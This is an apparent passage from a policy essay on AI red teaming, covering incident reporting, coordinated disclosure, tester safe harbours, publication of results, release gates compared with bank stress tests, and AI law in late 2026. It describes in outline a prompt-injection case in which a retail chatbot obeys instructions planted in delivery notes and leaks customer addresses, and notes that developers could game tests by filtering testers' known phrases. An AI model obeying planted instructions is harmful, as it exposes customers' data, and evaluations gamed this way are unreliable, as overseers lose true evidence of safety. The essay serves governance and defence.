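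The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over their licences, began collecting the reports instead through the *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (ASRS). Its staff remove the names, warn the industry about urgent hazards and publish many of the reports in a searchable database. The FAA generally will not fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

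EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others to report certain serious occurrences within 72 hours, and their organisation normally has another 72 hours to inform the authority. People can report other hazards voluntarily. Employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes revealed by these reports, but the protection does not cover deliberate misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

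An AI version could accept reports from red teamers and from employees who believe their company is ignoring a finding. Employees would need protection for breaking confidentiality agreements, as well as for admitting their own mistakes. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, because many crews fly the same type of aircraft but only a few companies build frontier models. A useful report has to describe the model and the attack, which may be enough to identify the company or even the team. The neutral body could keep the full report and publish only the general weakness, though other developers might then have trouble reproducing it.

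Such reports also can't show how common a failure is. NASA warns users of its database that reporting is voluntary, so the reports are not a representative sample. If AI companies sent in twice as many reports one year, the cause might be more dangerous models or staff who had come to trust the reporting system.

### Telling the maker first

Software researchers usually practise *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. Project Zero, a security team at Google, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker does so in time, the team usually gives users another 30 days to install the fix before publishing the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

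The deadline gives the maker a reason to act, and the delay protects users in the meantime. In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affected and when the deadline would expire, but not the technical details. AI developers could do the same with red team findings, so that the public would know a repair was due without yet learning how the attack worked.

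Suppose an outside researcher found the delivery-note attack in the retailer's live chatbot. She would tell the retailer, which could stop the chatbot from reading delivery notes within hours. But the supplier would have to fix the model's tendency to obey planted instructions, which might affect hundreds of other businesses. The retailer would need to send the supplier a *flaw report* with the model's version, the exact input and reply, the success rate over repeated attempts, the harm and any temporary precaution. The supplier could then warn its other customers without naming the retailer.

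*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models. It also calls for companies to accept reports about more than security, and for a shared centre to send each report to everyone affected. A researcher would then not have to guess which other models had the same flaw, or find a contact at each company.

A deadline works less well for flaws with no complete fix, such as prompt injection, but the supplier could still have to add a precaution or warn its customers by then. After the deadline, the researcher could publish a description of the general weakness but keep withholding any attack text that still works against other products.

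### Protection for outside testers

An outside researcher might not report what she finds if doing so could get her into trouble. Attacking a chatbot often breaks its terms of use, so the company could close her account or sue her. Companies' own testers don't face this risk, and contractors usually have a written agreement. Without protection, outside researchers take the greatest risk in testing a company's products, even though they are the freest to criticise it.

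Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for testers in 2024, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recounts. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it promises not to suspend testers' accounts for it. Testers need both, because a promise not to sue is little help if an automatic filter closes their account halfway through the work.

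Programmes for reporting software flaws already offer similar promises. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy is written for security flaws, so it is unclear whether it protects someone testing a hiring tool for bias. It also doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher.

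Companies reasonably worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. A university or other independent body could vouch for testers in advance, but that would exclude ordinary users who find a flaw by chance. A company could instead judge people by their conduct. A researcher testing a retailer's chatbot, for example, should use her own accounts, stop as soon as she sees a stranger's address, keep only the data she needs to prove the flaw, and report it promptly. A criminal could follow the earlier steps too, but would have little reason to report the flaw.

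### How much to publish

People who want full disclosure argue that nobody can check a result without knowing how the testers got it. The unexplained drop in risk ratings in the Japanese sample exercise came to light because the institute published the paperwork. McCaslin and colleagues also point to industries that misled the public with selective evidence. The drug company Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller for years before withdrawing the drug, Vioxx. An AI developer could mislead people more subtly by reporting only tests of a model with its safeguards on, which would not show what the model could do if someone got past them.

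Supporters of withholding reply that a red team's logs are instructions for an attack. The Canadian institute favors openness by default but advises evaluators to omit from public reports any working jailbreaks and anything that would let a reader infer them. It would still share them with developers and trusted government bodies. Its advice on questions about weapons is similar. Evaluators can describe how they built and checked the question set and perhaps invent a harmless example. The Japan AI Safety Institute is more cautious and calls for strict security around the whole red team report.

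Those who favour disclosure can answer that many attacks are simple enough for criminals to find on their own, as Microsoft's red team discovered, and that secrecy lets companies put off repairs. But finding an attack takes some time and skill that copying a published one does not, so delaying disclosure is worthwhile when the company can fix the flaw. If people have already downloaded the model, the company may be unable to fix their copies, and waiting for a repair could delay disclosure indefinitely.

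Publication can also spoil a test, because later models may learn to resist only the published attacks. Anthropic's 38,961 attacks are still useful for research, but a good score on them is now weaker evidence than a good score on unseen attacks. Reed and colleagues think publishing one sample question carries much less risk than publishing the whole set. The Canadian institute advises evaluators to hold back a large share of their questions, because developers can use published ones to generate similar questions for training. These positions are compatible, since one good example helps a reader understand a test without revealing most of it.

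There are strong reasons to withhold working attacks and dangerous knowledge, but these are only a small part of what reports leave out. An attacker gains little from learning how many attempts the testers made, how often their judge was wrong or what they were paid. It is harder to decide whether reports should list the harms that nobody tested, as Feffer and colleagues request, because such a list could point attackers towards weak spots. The retailer could tell its customers that the exercise covered only the chatbot, and tell its regulator that nobody had tested the help desk.

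When a company has to withhold something, the attestation in STREAM gives readers a partial substitute. Its value depends on the independent party's access and willingness to object. An auditor who had only read the retailer's report could not confirm much, but one who had run the secret attack 50 times before the repair and 50 times after it could publish both success rates without revealing the attack.

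## Whether red team results should decide release

Suppose the auditor's attack on the retailer's chatbot worked three times in 50 before the repair and not once in 50 afterwards. The second result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent. The managers must now decide whether to launch. They could have set a *release gate*, a rule that keeps the chatbot offline until testers produce specified evidence. They could instead launch with a low limit on refunds, monitor the chatbot for leaks and treat the red team's report as advice on what to monitor.

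People who model red teaming on aviation or medicine tend to favour making release depend on the results, because regulators in those fields must approve a product before it is released. Those who model it on banking point out that a simulated attack on a bank has no pass mark.

### Eight sectors compared

In December 2024 Microsoft brought together outside experts from eight fields and asked how each field tests for risk. Its *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, published in June 2025, sorts the fields roughly as follows.

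| Fields | What test results are for | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear power, drugs | Deciding whether anyone may use the product | Strong assurance of safety, but expensive and slow to adapt |
| Cybersecurity, bank stress tests | Showing managers and regulators where the risks are | Easier to adapt, but results lead to enforcement less often |
| Genome editing, nanoscience | Judging a particular use of the technology | Risks are clearer in a known use, but general limits are hard to set in advance |

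General-purpose AI most resembles the third group, because the same model can write a poem or move money. The experts also warned that early choices about testing are hard to reverse. Aviation, drug and nuclear regulators often built their systems after well-documented disasters, and those systems still reflect the problems of that time.

Another trade-off is between testing before sale and checking afterwards. In the final episode of Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the company's policy director Amanda Craig Deckard said that drug companies do not always carry out the follow-up studies that regulators require. Companies have a stronger reason to finish the tests that let them sell a drug than the studies that come later, and regulators lack the staff to chase every missing study. In cybersecurity, where few products have to be tested before sale, companies came to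 rely on outsiders who report flaws, and some pay them for it.

Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it would have to meet any release requirements that governments set. It also says that this work has shaped its contributions to public policy discussions. The experts wrote their own case studies, but Microsoft chose the fields and drew the lessons for AI. Some of the experts still defended strict approval, which makes the collection more useful than ordinary corporate lobbying.

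### Bank stress tests, where a poor result has a price

Bank stress tests are more binding than advice but less binding than a pass-or-fail gate. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, calculates how much a large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and whether it would have enough *capital* left. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors are affected.

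The Federal Reserve's (2026) scenario for 2026 covered two years in which unemployment rose to 10 per cent, house prices fell by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fell by 39 per cent. For banks with large trading businesses, it also included a market shock and the failure of their biggest trading partner. The banks supply detailed data on their loans, and the Federal Reserve estimates most of the losses with its own models. It publishes the scenario, the basic method and each bank's result. In June the Federal Reserve announced that all 32 banks had stayed above the minimum, despite more than $708 billion in hypothetical loan losses.

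A bank that does poorly in a stress test must hold more capital. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, explains in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that each bank has had a *stress capital buffer* since 2020. The buffer equals the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year's planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5 per cent. If a bank's ratio would fall from 12 to 9 per cent and its dividends come to 0.5 per cent, its buffer is 3.5 per cent, on top of a basic minimum of 4.5 per cent. The bank stays open, but it may have to pay its shareholders less.

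The retailer could copy this by tying the chatbot's refund limit to its test results. The limit might be $50 after a round with no successful attacks, and $10 after a round with a few. This would work for refunds, where the limit caps the loss, but not for leaked addresses.

The first stress test, in 2009, covered 19 institutions and found that ten needed a total of $75 billion in extra capital. Nine of them raised what they needed from private investors within six months. In her case study for *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, law professor Kathryn Judge writes that regulators dared to run such a demanding test partly because Congress had already provided $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to rescue a bank that failed. Without such a backstop, regulators hesitate to publish results that might start a panic. The retailer's managers would similarly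 find it easier to order an honest test if human staff could take over from the chatbot.

Banks adapted once the results affected their profits. Barr says that in the late 2010s some bought cheap, short-term contracts that would pay out in a recession like the one in the test. These contracts reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but offered little protection, because renewing them would have become too expensive as soon as an actual downturn began. An AI developer could do much the same by adding a filter that recognises the testers' favourite phrases.

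The test can also become predictable without anyone cheating. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* cites a 2017 government working paper that compared the banks' loan loss rates in two scenarios, one harsher than the other. Plotted against each other, the two sets of rates fell nearly on a straight line, so the second scenario added little information.

Banks complain instead that the Federal Reserve's stress tests are too secretive. Covas (2024), testifying to Congress, said that undisclosed and inaccurate models leave banks unsure how much capital they will need, so they hold more than necessary. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, thinks worries that disclosure would let banks game the tests are overstated. Bank trade groups sued over the secrecy in December 2024. On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its scenarios and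 models every year, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results, which it expects to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Barr, who had earlier compared full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance, voted against the changes.

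Barr would rather separate the test from the capital requirement. A fixed rule would set the requirement, high enough to make up for the change, and the Federal Reserve could then vary its scenarios freely and keep its models private. He accepts that a fixed rule would fit individual banks less well. If AI companies made the same separation, red teamers could try anything, because no launch would depend on their score. But a company would still need some other protection against releasing a dangerous system, just as banks would still have to hold capital.

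### What the law requires in late 2026

As of early December 2026, EU law required adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, but no law in the EU or the United States required official approval before every release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on a milder duty to adopt and publish a safety framework.

| Rule | Who must test | What they must report | Whether a bad result can stop release |
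|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Records of adversarial testing, if the authorities ask; serious incidents | No prior approval, but the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Safety chapter of the EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | A report on each model to the EU's AI Office, normally before release | Yes, if the company itself judges the risk unacceptable |
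| California's SB 53 | No set test; large frontier developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risk | A public framework, a summary of assessments at release, and critical incidents within 15 days | No official veto |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No set test; similar duties to California's | A public framework, and incidents within 72 hours | No official veto |
| US voluntary framework | Developers that accept the government's invitation | No public reporting duty | Not under the framework itself |
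| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Frontier developers, with independent organisations reviewing their work | Information about models, risk plans and safety incidents | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to conduct and document adversarial testing in order to find and reduce systemic risks. It does not set a minimum number of testers or a passing score. The Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026, and it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

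Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Under its safety chapter, a signatory decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and goes ahead with a model only if it judges that the model stays within that level. The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it, so the company itself decides whether to proceed. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with Article 55.

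SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A company whose framework promises not to release a model above some threshold therefore breaks the law if it releases one. Companies that promise less face less risk of a penalty, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep promises vague.

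New York's legislature came closer to setting a condition for release. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and made the act more like California's law.

The US federal government's framework for testing AI models before public release covers one danger, that a model could carry out cyberattacks. Companies may decline to take part. President Trump ordered the framework on June 2, 2026, and officials finished it by early August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

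Congress may add binding rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). This is closer to an emergency power than to an approval system. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

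An earlier draft would have overridden many state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework so far but judged it harmful on balance because of the override. Saxena reported in September that the office of Lori Trahan, who helped write the draft, said it would make the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois a federal matter. Other proposals are narrower. According to WLRN, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down, and the planned Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. As described, neither would make release depend on a test result.

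No rule in the table covers the retailer's chatbot, because the retailer doesn't develop frontier models. Its supplier might have to test the model, but nobody would have to test it when it is connected to the retailer's accounts.

### Developers' own release rules

Large developers have set their own release criteria. Microsoft (2022) tells its product teams to define "Responsible Release Criteria" for performance and for each type of error, plan how to measure them and document the results before release. The company's AI red team has a narrower role. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, said on Microsoft's podcast that it is like an indicator light. Other staff measure how widespread a problem is, and others fix it. A red team finding therefore starts an investigation, and the measurements that follow are a better basis for a release threshold than the finding itself.

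Frontier developers usually set thresholds for what a model can do. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. Google's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds. A company can still release a model that exceeds a threshold if it decides that the safeguards are strong enough, and red teamers help test whether they are. Amazon followed this pattern after its uplift study found a problem in the radiological field.

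In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic said in the system card that its written safety policy had not required this. Managers based the decision on test results, but they used their own judgement instead of a threshold fixed beforehand. Managers with a greater need for revenue could have decided otherwise on the same results.

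A company can also change the requirements it sets for itself. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause the training of more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A company that pauses alone might only lose the market to a less careful competitor, which gave both companies a reason for these policies but is also a reason to have requirements that apply to every company.

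### The case for a gate

Some harms cannot be reversed after release. A developer might learn through monitoring that its downloadable model had helped people make a virus, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

A release gate also makes companies produce evidence. In Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Daniel Carpenter, who studies drug regulation at Harvard, calls the FDA a "veto player" because a company can't sell a new drug until the agency agrees. He thinks that without this power companies would run fewer randomised trials, and doctors would know less about which drugs work. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Benamouzig and Carpenter trace much of the world's drug testing to the rule that a company needs authorisation before it can earn money from a drug. One industry's history can't prove that the veto caused all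 this testing, but the veto does give companies a clear incentive to test. AI developers have no comparable reason to pay for large trials with people, and Chad Atalla, a Microsoft scientist, said in the Microsoft series that the field does nothing equivalent to a phase 3 trial.

Companies may welcome a rule that also binds their competitors. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recalled that telecoms firms approached the government in about 2018 and asked it to make their security work a legal requirement. Their boards kept asking whether they had to spend the money and whether their rivals were spending it too. A common rule would let managers answer yes to both questions.

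Experience in aviation supports making release depend on red team results, but the decision is only as reliable as the evidence that reaches the person making it. Regulators had to approve the 737 MAX before airlines could fly it, and they did so without learning about the simulator session that had exposed the danger.

### The case against a gate

One argument against letting red team results decide release is that no number of failed attacks proves a system safe, so an official pass could give customers more confidence than the evidence supports. Aviation regulators reduce this problem by accepting several kinds of evidence. Alp, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, notes that manufacturers can use analysis, inspection or the design of the system, as well as testing, to show that they have met a requirement.

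A pass mark also gives the company a reason to hire weak testers. Suppose the retailer may launch only if its red team finds no critical flaw, and the chatbot has one. A team with a 90 per cent chance of finding the flaw leaves a 10 per cent chance of launching on schedule, while a team with a 30 per cent chance of finding it leaves a 70 per cent chance. Managers who care about the launch date would prefer the second team, even if they never said so. The banks' recession contracts show that large firms respond to incentives like this.

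Requiring tests before release can also delay useful products or keep them off the market. Timo Minssen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, said in the episode with Carpenter that trials of high-risk medical devices can take years and cost millions of dollars, which keeps small companies out. Patients may also suffer while they wait for a device that works. Carpenter sees a similar danger with drugs, some of which never reach the market because testing would cost more than they could earn. The FDA has responded by approving some drugs on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour. Carpenter wants companies to follow up after approval, but Craig Deckard found that they don't always do so. Atalla doubts that each new AI model could go through a phase 3 trial before release, and suggests running long studies in the background.

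Minssen still thinks strict testing is right for high-risk devices, such as those that keep patients alive, and wrong for simple ones. The same rule makes sense for AI. A chatbot that invents refund terms can be released with monitoring, because the retailer can correct the terms and repay the customer. A downloadable model that might help someone make a weapon should have to pass strict testing before release.

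Much of the remaining disagreement disappears if a bad result can delay release but a clean result is not enough to justify it. One confirmed leak is reason enough to postpone the launch until the engineers have fixed the flaw and retested. Fifty failed attacks prove much less, so the retailer could also require the payment service's checks, then offer the chatbot to 1 per cent of its customers and expand from there. American nuclear regulators already require an operator to correct the weakness when a plant loses a force-on-force exercise, but winning one does not exempt the plant from any of its engineering analysis.

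This arrangement strengthens the incentive to hire weak testers, since a finding can only delay the launch. Someone other than the company would have to choose the testers, or at least check how good they are by planting flaws for them to find. For frontier models, a government agency could do this if it had enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed federal gate would constrain releases only to the extent that the testing agency could keep up with new models. It adds that because there are about five frontier labs, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. An agency that fell behind would have to delay finished models or rush their tests.
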